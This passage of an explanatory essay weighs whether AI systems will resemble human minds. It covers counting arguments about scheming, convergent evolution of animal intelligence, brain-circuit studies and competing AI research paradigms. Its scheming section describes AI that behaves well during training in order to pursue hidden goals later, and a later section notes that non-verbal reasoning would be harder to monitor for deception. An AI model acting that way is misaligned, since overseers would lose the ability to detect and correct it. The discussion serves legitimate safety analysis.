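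These experiments have limits. To extend their results from random weights to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that the probability of training finding a function is roughly proportional to the number of weight settings that produce it. The evidence for that assumption comes from much smaller systems than today's language models. The bias also depends on the design. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), an architecture's bias towards a particular level of complexity is already visible before training, and one type of neuron is popular because its bias towards simple functions often suits the task. Most importantly, simple functions aren't necessarily humanlike, so a bias towards them shows that training doesn't sample functions evenly, but not whether it favours humanlike minds.

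### The dispute over counting arguments

The sharpest debate about this concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith argued that we should take scheming seriously because very many goals could lead a model to scheme, while few would lead it to behave well without deception. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning can be used to "prove" something false.

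Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong. Judging by that count, the network should have memorised its examples and failed on new ones, but it learned to add. Training can avoid bad solutions even when they are nearby. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training data and fail elsewhere. They found such networks close to the good one that ordinary training reached, which scored 98.5% on new data.

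Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI stores its goal in a separate component where any goal could be swapped in. Keeping the rest of the system ready to serve any possible goal takes a lot of resources, and networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable modules. This weakens the idea that training picks a goal at random from a list, but it doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which only says that the combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

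The best reply is that Belrose and Pope should have counted weight settings or programs rather than functions. Several people, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, argued this in the discussion below the essay. Suppose a network has 100 bits to set. If memorising the examples takes 50 of them, the other 50 can be anything, so 2⁵⁰ settings memorise the examples. If a general rule takes only ten, 2⁹⁰ settings implement it, about a trillion times as many. Counting this way predicts that networks will learn the rule, so the addition example doesn't refute this version of the argument.

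Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that a corrected count still gives reason to worry. A program that leaves its goal blank, to be filled by whatever is in memory, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. And a capable system with almost any goal could see that giving correct answers in training serves that goal, so good performance wouldn't rule the goal out. Byrnes grants that this depends on the system being able to scheme, and he agrees that counting adds almost nothing if there are other reasons to think it can't or won't.

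Another participant pointed to an experiment in which a system was trained on video game levels where the coin was always at the far right. The system learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training rounds fixed this. The system had learned the wrong goal when the training levels didn't distinguish it from the right one, but a few informative examples were enough to teach it the right goal, even though countless stranger goals also fitted those examples.

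Belrose and Pope's criticism refutes an argument that simply counts possible goals. It doesn't justify their own estimate that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, because refuting an argument for something is not evidence against it. They give only brief reasons for that estimate. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue.

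### What human text changes

Pretraining on human writing is a strong reason to expect language models to bear at least some resemblance to us. Bostrom allowed in 2012 that a digital mind made directly from a human template, such as an emulated brain, might inherit human motives, though copying or later changes could corrupt them. A language model is a weaker case of the same kind, since it learns from what people wrote rather than from their brains.

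Belrose and Pope are optimistic because they hold that a goal is a pattern in behaviour. They argue that if the training data shows people pursuing certain goals and a model reproduces that behaviour well, we can describe the model as pursuing similar goals, and there is no further fact about an alien actor behind the behaviour. The way models generalise gives this view some support. Assistants can follow instructions in other languages even though developers wrote the instruction examples in English, which suggests that they learned something broader than the examples. But Belrose and Pope concede that human text contains contradictory patterns, and that nobody knows which of them a model will follow in unfamiliar situations.

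On the pessimistic view, a system can predict human writing by learning only how humans sound, much as a sober actor can convincingly play a drunk. As with the two skull networks, humanlike output could come from very different internal workings, and Karpathy's contrast between animals and language models gives a reason to expect such a difference between humans and language models. Humanlike answers in tests may not carry over to real use if a model can distinguish tests from real use, and rewards in post-training can move a model away from the human writing it started with.

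The evidence favours the optimists on behaviour in familiar situations, where language models behave more like people than a chess program does. It doesn't settle what a model's goals are or what it would do in situations that no human has written about.

### What survives of the argument

The modest conclusion still holds in full, and the orthogonality thesis holds as a claim about what is possible. Together they imply that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will be kind or reasonable.

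The strong conclusion may still be true, but its defenders have to argue from how AIs are trained. They could argue that rewards favour some inhuman goal over a human one, or that human values are too complicated for training to find. People who expect AIs to be humanlike also have to argue from training. Yudkowsky himself recommends in his essay working out what a mind will do from how it is made.

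The size of the space matters most when the way of making minds changes. Almost everything we know about language models comes from transformers that learned from human text. If a system learned entirely by trial and error in a simulated world, without human text, we would have much less reason to expect it to resemble a person or a language model.

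## What does the repeated evolution of intelligence show?

Evolution is the only process besides engineering known to have produced minds, and it has produced clever animals on widely separated branches of the tree of life. If those animals evolved the same kind of mind independently, that would suggest that there are few good designs for a mind, and that AI developers might end up with one of them too.

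### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life from about 500 million years ago. He thought a second run would probably produce nothing like a human, because which animals survive a mass extinction is partly luck and each accident affects what can evolve later. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the fossils discussed in Gould's book, took the opposite view in *Life's Solution* (2003). He argued that few designs work, so evolution produces them repeatedly, and that something like human intelligence was almost bound to appear eventually. The camera eye is a standard example of such convergent evolution. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved a lens that focuses an image onto a retina.

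Gould and Conway Morris were partly describing life at different levels of detail. Gould followed particular lineages, while Conway Morris looked for functions. The eye fits both accounts, because human and octopus eyes do the same job but are wired differently. The nerve fibres in a human eye run across the front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit, while those in an octopus eye run behind the retina and leave none.

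Nobody can rerun the history of animals, but the biologist Richard Lenski did something similar with bacteria. In 1988, he started growing twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor in identical flasks, with a little glucose to eat. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells, often through mutations in the same genes, though seldom through exactly the same mutations. The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to eat it after about 31,500 generations, but none of the other eleven had done so after 60,000.

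Lenski's team had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so Zachary Blount could thaw bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared several times, but only in bacteria from about generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change had apparently made citrate use much easier to evolve, which is the kind of dependence on history that Gould had in mind.

But the result depends on the conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues gave *E. coli* citrate and very little else, and obtained 46 independent citrate-eating strains, with the first mutations appearing in as few as 12 generations. Strong selection can make an outcome routine that is rare under weak selection. In both experiments, the bacteria relied on a citrate-transport gene that *E. coli* already had, and Van Hofwegen's team never got a citrate-eater from bacteria that lacked it. The ability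 worked in much the same way each time it evolved because the bacteria had inherited the same gene.

### Similar abilities in very different brains

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares clever animals, starting from this ancestor. Our line split from that of crows and ravens about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Yet complex learning, memory and tool use appear in all of these lineages. *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that ravens plan ahead and that octopuses unscrew jar lids and carry shells as shields.

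The brains of mammals, birds and octopuses look very different. Mammals have a neocortex, an outer sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead of layers, and most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

Similar feats don't prove that the minds behind them work in similar ways. A captive crow named Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food from a tube. But in 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of her species routinely bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been following a habit of her species rather than working out a new solution. Shulman and Bostrom also question whether a crow's or an octopus's way of thinking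 could be extended to human level. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their methods don't carry over easily to other tasks.

### Bird and mammal brains compared cell by cell

Birds and mammals are the best groups for comparing the brains behind behaviour, because biologists have argued about those brains for decades. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten traced the connections in a part of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different areas, which suggested that they had evolved separately.

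In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that bear on this dispute. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three animals process sensory information through a chain of three kinds of excitatory neuron, which make other neurons more active. The first kind receives the signal, the second combines it with other signals, and the third sends the result out of the region. The researchers injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells take up into their DNA. This marked the neurons born at that time, so the researchers could later see where they ended up.

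The animals' circuits are similar but develop differently. In mice, the neurons that combine signals are born last. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the receiving neurons are born first, and the last-born neurons don't join the circuit. A second region of the chick's brain has a similar circuit, but there, when a neuron is born doesn't predict its role. In geckos, one circuit seemed to develop in the mammalian order and another in the bird order, though this finding is based on only eight embryos.

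Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also measured which genes were active in about 3,100 chick and 3,600 mouse neurons born early in development, and used software to group them by similarity. Four of the six groups of excitatory neurons came almost entirely from one species, but none of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, did.

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast in adult animals. They measured gene activity in 91,829 cells from chicken brains and compared them with mouse and lizard cells using three methods. Nearly every inhibitory neuron type in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were also alike, but those elsewhere had changed a great deal.

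One exception was a group of chicken neurons that resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, found the same match by comparing stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in a cell.

Birds and mammals therefore have similar abilities and broadly similar circuit layouts, but many of the excitatory cell types in those circuits differ. Their inhibitory cells are also similar, but both groups probably inherited them from a common ancestor, so this similarity is not evidence of convergence.

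The conclusion that the circuits themselves evolved separately depends on the assumption, made by Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, that an inherited circuit would still develop in the inherited way. But development can change while its end product stays the same. Zaremba and colleagues found that neurons from two different areas of the chick embryo become partly alike late in development, so similar adult cells need not share an origin. Experts interviewed by Quanta Magazine disagreed about whether the results favoured Karten or Puelles, and a leader of the research said that both had been right.

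Better searches may also find more features inherited from a common ancestor. Cajal-Retzius cells are among the first neurons to form in the mammalian cortex, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found none in the chick. More recent work described in Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026) compared animals from fish to chickens and found cells in non-mammals that share the core genetic regulators of Cajal-Retzius cells.

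### What the animals inherited

Shared ancestry makes the animal cases less independent than they look, the same problem Galton raised about cultures. Shulman and Bostrom point out that eyes evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share control genes, such as PAX6, that were already present in a common ancestor. Apes, crows and octopuses share a larger inheritance, since their neurons also came from a common ancestor, although some biologists think that comb jellies evolved neurons separately.

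The octopus is the most independent of these cases because its line split from ours first, and its brain is the least like ours. Crows share far more ancestry with us, and their circuits are more similar. We would expect this pattern if inheritance explained much of the similarity in design. Two comparisons are too few to establish this explanation, but they fit what the neuroscientist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine, that there are only limited ways to build an intelligent brain within vertebrates and that outside them "it's a wild west".

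### The observer selection effect

Some writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, have argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom object that we would find that intelligence had evolved on Earth however unlikely that was. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did, so we can't infer from our own existence whether we were lucky.

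Researchers disagree about how to correct for this. Under one rule, the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. Our existence is then no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, but features that observers don't need can still be informative. Suppose we consider it equally likely that echolocation is found on every planet with observers or on only 1% of them. Finding it on Earth makes the first hypothesis 100 times as likely as the second. The intelligence of crows and octopuses is evidence of this kind, because it evolved outside our lineage.

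Under a second rule, the self-indication assumption, we also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, vastly more observers exist, so this rule all but excludes the possibility that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion about the world with almost no empirical evidence.

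Under the self-sampling assumption, the evidence from animals still allows several readings, three of which Shulman lists in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be hard. Or the common ancestor may, by rare luck, have had a nervous system that was easy to extend, and all its descendants inherited it.

Timing gives some information about the second possibility. If many people each had one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, those who succeeded would have spent about equally long on each hard lock, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years. Similarly, we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so if it required several hard steps, they should be spread over Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one such step is likely to have occurred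 in the six million years since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, though one would be enough to make human-level intelligence rare.

Even if intelligence evolves easily, it may not always have the same design. In the easy scenario that Shulman and Bostrom describe, many simple algorithms for intelligence are easy to find, so separate lineages could each evolve a different one.

### From animals to AI

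AI developers copy one another, so similarity between their systems is weaker evidence of a single good solution than similarity that evolved separately in animals such as crows and apes. Language models also learn from human writing, so any humanlike abilities they have didn't arise independently of human intelligence.

Karpathy's point about optimisation pressure also applies to AI developers, because they choose what to reward. The citrate experiments suggest that this choice matters a great deal. Developers who train hard for the same tests will probably get the same abilities, as Van Hofwegen's team did with citrate, but those who reward different things have less reason to expect the same results.

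AI developers also face looser energy limits than evolution did. Animals have to fuel their brains with food, and Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence can require more energy and slow an animal's development. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while each of the many processors that trained Olmo 3 draws hundreds of watts. If the need to save energy helped to make bird and mammal circuits alike, AI developers are under less pressure to arrive at the same layout, and they can use designs that need more energy than any animal could get from food. They still have to pay for chips and electricity, but those costs needn't favour the designs that suit living cells.

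The animal evidence gives good reason to expect that an AI project with no access to existing designs would develop similar abilities if it trained for similar tasks. It gives weaker reason to expect a similar overall layout, since birds and mammals started with many of the same parts, and little reason to expect the same components. A project that started with very different parts would be more like the octopus.

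## What does each research paradigm aim to build in the end?

Researchers who use similar methods can aim to build very different systems. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) separates a paradigm's techniques, such as neural networks or reinforcement learning, from its artefacts, the kinds of system people expect to build. In self-driving car research, for example, the intended artefact changed from a system that helps a human driver to a car that drives itself.

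As of late 2026, researchers are pursuing or preparing for at least eight paradigms. Most use neural networks, so their techniques overlap, but the systems they aim to build range from a digital employee to a predictor with no goals.

### Language models trained with rewards

Language models such as Olmo 3 learn to predict text and then to earn reward. The case for continuing to build models this way began with scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's size and its performance. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's average prediction error fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, as long as data and computation didn't limit performance. Ten times as many weights therefore cut the error by about 16%. Reinforcement learning has since added a second way to improve a model.

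The laboratories aim to build a general digital worker. Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, says they use "agent" to mean almost an employee or an intern. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in a 2024 essay and imagined millions of copies of a model, each able to work alone for days or weeks, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

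This paradigm has produced the strongest general-purpose systems of late 2026. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic expect it to go much further, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Others have left large laboratories to look for other approaches. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, founded Core Automation because he thinks models will stay limited until they can learn continuously.

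### Agents that learn from experience

David Silver, who played a central part in the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think human data is the wrong foundation for AI. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that the best human data is running out and can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent that acts and observes the results produces its own new data, which gets harder as the agent improves.

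In its standard form, reinforcement learning maximises the expected value of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps further away counts for about 37% as much. A γ closer to 1 gives more weight to the distant future, which matters to Silver and Sutton because they want agents that pursue goals over months or years.

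They also want the rewards to come from the world. An expert who rates a cake recipe judges it before anyone has tasted it, so an agent trained on those ratings can't discover recipes that the expert wrongly dismisses. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted gives what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. To let users steer such an agent, they suggest a second network that chooses which signals to reward. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the combination if the user is dissatisfied.

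Silver and Sutton's best evidence from mathematics is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Mathematics is a favourable case because the checker takes little compute and is never wrong. They acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind mastered simulated problems with precisely defined rewards but didn't extend that success to open-ended problems.

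Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed co-founded Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they say they want to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. They reason that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it always needs correcting.

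### World models that plan

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen next, ideally including the effects of the system's own actions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and long Meta's chief AI scientist, put one at the centre of the design he proposed in a position paper (LeCun, 2022). Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the design's six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts future states, and the actor proposes actions. A cost module scores the predicted states, a short-term memory stores them, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task.

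LeCun doesn't want the world model to predict every pixel. A driver needs to predict where the other cars will be but not how each leaf will move. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore predicts representations. Training reduces

L = distance between P(E(xₜ), aₜ) and E(xₜ₊₁)

where xₜ is what the system observes at time t, aₜ is its action, E is the network that turns observations into representations, and P is the predictor. There is an easy way to cheat. If E produces the same numbers for every observation, the prediction is always perfect and useless. Developers prevent this collapse in several ways, for instance by adding a penalty when the representations vary too little.

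To plan, the system represents the goal in the same way and uses the predictor to search for a sequence of actions that ends close to it. It typically carries out only the first part of the sequence before observing again and replanning. Predicting representations instead of pixels saves a lot of computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that planning with Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds per action, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

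In the full design, world models at several levels predict over different timescales, so an agent could plan a journey at one level and its footsteps at another. The agent acts to keep its costs, which a cost module computes, low. Designers would permanently fix one part of this module, and another part would learn to predict future costs.

Current systems are far from that. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the planning results of earlier JEPAs "promising yet still limited". *LeWAM* (2026) presents a JEPA that learns its representations, its predictor and a policy for choosing actions in one stage of training, and its developers believe it is the first to do so. It has about 17 million parameters, while the larger Olmo 3 has about 1,900 times as many. LeCun has left Meta for his start-up AMI, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers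 large language models a dead end. *Billions Chasing "Spatial Intelligence"*, in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, quotes an AMI co-founder as saying that the company is still researching and building, with no announced product.

Other developers use the term "world model" for quite different designs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a transformer that generates images, video and 3D scenes and improves with more training computation, as language models do. PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, is an intermediate design. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), it predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns them back into video, so people can compare the prediction with what really happens.

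### Neural networks combined with symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules alongside what they learn. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called for a hybrid architecture with built-in prior knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models. A cognitive model, in his sense, is an explicit record of the things in a situation and how they relate. If a character in a story carries a cup from the kitchen to the garden, such a system would update its record of where the cup is rather than rely on a neural network to track it implicitly.

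This paradigm has no single training objective. In one common method, which Chaubard outlines in *Shots on Goal*, a neural network proposes short programs, and ordinary software runs them on the examples and rejects those that give the wrong answer. The system can save useful pieces of the successful programs in a library and retrain the network to use them.

The intended system would reason reliably from knowledge that people can inspect and correct. Partial versions already work well. AlphaProof combines a learned network with an exact proof checker, and language models now write programs and run them. Marcus's fuller proposal, in which explicit models of the world guide everything the system does, hasn't yet produced a general system that rivals language models.

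### Brain-like AI and copies of brains

Steven Byrnes, one of the critics of Belrose and Pope, studies what would happen if someone built an AI that learns as the brain does, though he doesn't recommend building one. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which makes up about 96% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, starts out knowing nothing useful, but it builds a world model and makes plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives such as hunger, and it rewards or punishes the learning subsystem.

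An AI built this way would learn throughout its life, and its motives would depend heavily on the drives its programmers wrote. Byrnes worries most that nobody knows how to write the drives behind human kindness. Nobody has the full learning algorithm either, though Chaubard lists several attempts at parts of it. Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward method, for example, trains each layer of a network separately instead of sending error signals back through all of them.

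Whole brain emulation aims to copy one person's brain accurately on a computer, rather than to build a system that earns reward. Copying the brain would avoid having to understand its algorithm. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described three stages: scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also omits much of what a simulation needs, including how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with learning.

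### Systems without an agent at the centre

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that advanced AI has to be one agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. To design a bridge, one service might draft plans, another test them in simulation and a third estimate costs, while people choose among the results. Developers train each service for its task by whatever method works best. Some services develop new services, so the collection could become superhuman without any part pursuing a long-term goal.

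The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as writing that he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted. Businesses already buy AI as a service, which fits his picture, but a single language model now does many of the jobs that he would have given to specialised systems.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, goes further and wants a system that has no goals and takes no actions. He and his colleagues proposed it in 2025 under the name Scientist AI, and he founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it. One part proposes theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions:

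P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data), summed over theories

Suppose a system has to estimate the risk that a drug trial will harm patients. One theory, with a probability of 0.7, implies a risk of 1%, and another, with a probability of 0.3, implies a risk of 40%. Weighting each estimate by its theory's probability gives a risk of 12.7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would underestimate the risk at 1%.

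In this design, human text is evidence about what people have written, not a pattern to imitate. The predictor has to explain why someone wrote a sentence, even if the sentence is false. Bengio and his colleagues want to use the finished system for research and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The design is still a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that a predictor as capable as the best language models could be trained to stay free of goals.

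### The end points compared

The table describes what each paradigm is meant to produce, which can differ greatly from what exists today. "Legibility" means how easily people could find out what the system knows and why it answers or acts as it does. Several entries are inferences from the proposals.

| Intended system | Learned world model | Planning | Goals of its own | Learning after deployment | Human-derived content | Legibility |
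|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reinforcement learning | Implicit | Yes, largely in written reasoning | Users set tasks, but training may add goals | Limited so far | Very high | Partial |
| Agent that learns from experience | Yes | Yes | Yes, from rewards | Continuous | Low | Low |
| LeCun's planner | Yes | Yes, by search | Yes, from built-in costs | Yes | Low | Partial |
| Neural and symbolic hybrid | Partly built by hand | Yes, with explicit rules | Optional | Optional | High | High in the symbolic part |
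| Brain-like AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, from built-in drives | Continuous | Low at first | Low |
| Whole brain emulation | Copied from a person | Yes | Yes, the person's | Continuous | Almost total | Low |
| Drexler's services | In some services | Within a task | No | Mostly through new versions | Varies | Varies |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Evaluates plans but carries out none | No | Yes, as data arrives | High, as evidence | High |

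Nearly all of these designs include a world model and some ability to plan, which is unsurprising because it is hard to do well in an unfamiliar situation without predicting what will happen. The designs differ most clearly in whether the system has its own goals, how much it takes from people, and whether it keeps learning.

The experience-based agent, LeCun's planner and brain-like AI have almost the same entries. Each would learn a world model, plan with it, pursue rewards or low costs that its designers define, and keep learning. The three schools share influences, so they did not arrive at this design entirely independently. By 1990, Sutton was publishing algorithms that learn a world model and plan with it, and all three schools take animals as an example. They still disagree about how the system should learn. Silver and Sutton rely on reward, while LeCun wants most learning to come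 from predicting observations, whether or not there is a reward.

### Do tools turn into agents?

If agents perform better than everything else, the division over goals might disappear as developers abandon the other designs. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He starts from a distinction drawn by Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator. A tool works out which action would score best and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent takes the action itself.

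Gwern's economic argument is that people are slow. Suppose an AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job and a person spends the other hour checking the work. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours and the person accounts for 92% of it. However fast the AI gets, the job can't become more than ten times faster unless the person does less. People may also stop being useful as checkers. Chess players once did better by choosing among a program's suggested moves, but Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games between these human-computer teams.

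He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can also choose what to learn from. For instance, a medical trial that stops as soon as the evidence is clear can need far fewer patients than one whose size was fixed in advance.

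Much of Gwern's evidence for this second argument concerns choices inside a computation. He counts even a network's attention mechanism as a kind of action. But a network can use attention without having any goal in the outside world. Scientist AI could use it, and could work out which experiment would be most informative, while leaving people to decide whether to run it. The claim that an agent can always imitate a tool also concerns only the best possible agent, and training may not produce one that refrains from acting when it should.

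The economic argument is stronger, and events have largely supported it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that developers are making their AIs more agentic because customers want this and it makes business sense. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner use it as an agent, since it is one of the owner's most capable resources.

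People who design non-agents can accept most of this. Drexler's services are allowed to act as long as each has a bounded task. A service that writes and tests a program overnight removes most of the human delay without needing a long-term goal. Bengio's predictor doesn't have to beat agents at their work if its job is to check them. A buyer may also prefer a slower system if an agent's rare mistakes are very expensive. Gwern himself lists regulation and fear of rare disasters among the things that could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

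His argument therefore gives good reason to expect many agents, but less reason to expect that only agents will survive. It also has little bearing on the other columns of the table. An emulated person and an agent trained from scratch in a simulator would both be agents, but they would have different knowledge and goals.

### Are language models moving towards their rivals?

Language models now use tools, write out plans and keep notes between conversations, which brings their abilities closer to those of the rival designs. Silver and Sutton treat agents that run code and operate a computer as early signs of the change they predict. A reward for code that passes a test also fits their definition of a grounded reward.

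Work that began without human examples has also started to use them. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without any human games, but AlphaProof began with a pretrained language model and human proofs. Language models, meanwhile, have gone from learning almost entirely from human text to learning partly from their own attempts. In both lines of work, the share of learning that comes from people now lies between the two starting points, so they have converged however that share is measured, as long as the order stays the same. The evidence is limited to one feature and, on the AlphaProof side, one system. World Labs' choice of a transformer for Atlas is a similar case in architecture, as is Chaubard's suggestion of using one to propose programs in the neural and symbolic recipe.

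Systems that can remember the same things may still differ in design. An assistant that saves and rereads notes can remember a user's preferences without changing its weights, whereas Oak Lab wants the weights themselves to keep changing. In 2025, Karpathy still listed the lack of continual learning among the main reasons language models couldn't work like employees. Whether notes close this gap depends partly on how learning is defined, since Silver and Sutton count adaptation within the context as a form of learning from experience. A practical test would be to have both kinds of system spend months practicing a skill that notes can't convey, such as controlling an unfamiliar machine, and see whether both improve.

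Planning raises the same difficulty. A language model reasons mostly in words, while a JEPA searches through lists of numbers, though both may choose the same action. Silver and Sutton expect agents to find ways of thinking that are more efficient than human language. If language models also stop reasoning in words, they will become more like competing designs, and their reasoning will be harder for people to read.

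### Different designs, different hazards

The choice of paradigm affects what can go wrong. An agent that learns by trial and error may do damage while it explores. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long periods of autonomy leave people fewer chances to intervene, though they hope that an agent could notice people's distress and change course. A planner like LeCun's searches for actions that score well in its world model, so it may pick a bad action because the model predicts the results wrongly. An emulation would have the faults of the person it copies, and could itself be mistreated. Drexler's services may become dangerous when combined into a system that nobody designed as a whole. Anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by connecting its answers to a program that acts on them.

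Safety methods don't always carry over between paradigms either. People can look for signs of deception in a language model's written reasoning, but a JEPA's plan contains no sentences to read. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the simpler example of a classifier, which is much easier to interpret if it is a small decision tree than if it is a deep neural network.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also examined which safety issues researchers had studied in each paradigm. They sorted about 111,000 documents, 11,000 of them research papers, by keywords for 14 groups of techniques, ten kinds of artefact and 22 safety issues. In papers from 2010 to 2018, work on adversarial attacks, which use subtly altered inputs to fool a system, was linked only to neural networks, and work on giving a system the right goals was linked only to reinforcement learning. They found no link between reinforcement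 learning and safe exploration, even though reinforcement learning systems learn by exploring. These counts measure how much attention researchers gave each issue, not how dangerous it is, and the researchers warn that their database may have missed the venues that published such work.

Safety research has also been slow to address new paradigms. Symbolic methods for representing knowledge were most prominent in AI research in the mid-1980s but in safety research only in the early 1990s, and agents showed a similar delay about a decade later. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues put the lag at roughly five years. This estimate is approximate because it comes from comparing a few peaks and includes only about 1,500 research papers on safety. If the pattern still holds, a paradigm that overtook language models would be in wide use for years before safety methods were designed for it.

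## Why do current AI designs resemble one another, and will that last?

AI researchers ultimately want to build very different systems, but most language models they release today share one architecture. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with leading recent models and noted how similar their structure still was. His comparison covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their best models, so outsiders can't check how closely those follow the same architecture.

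### The shared plan

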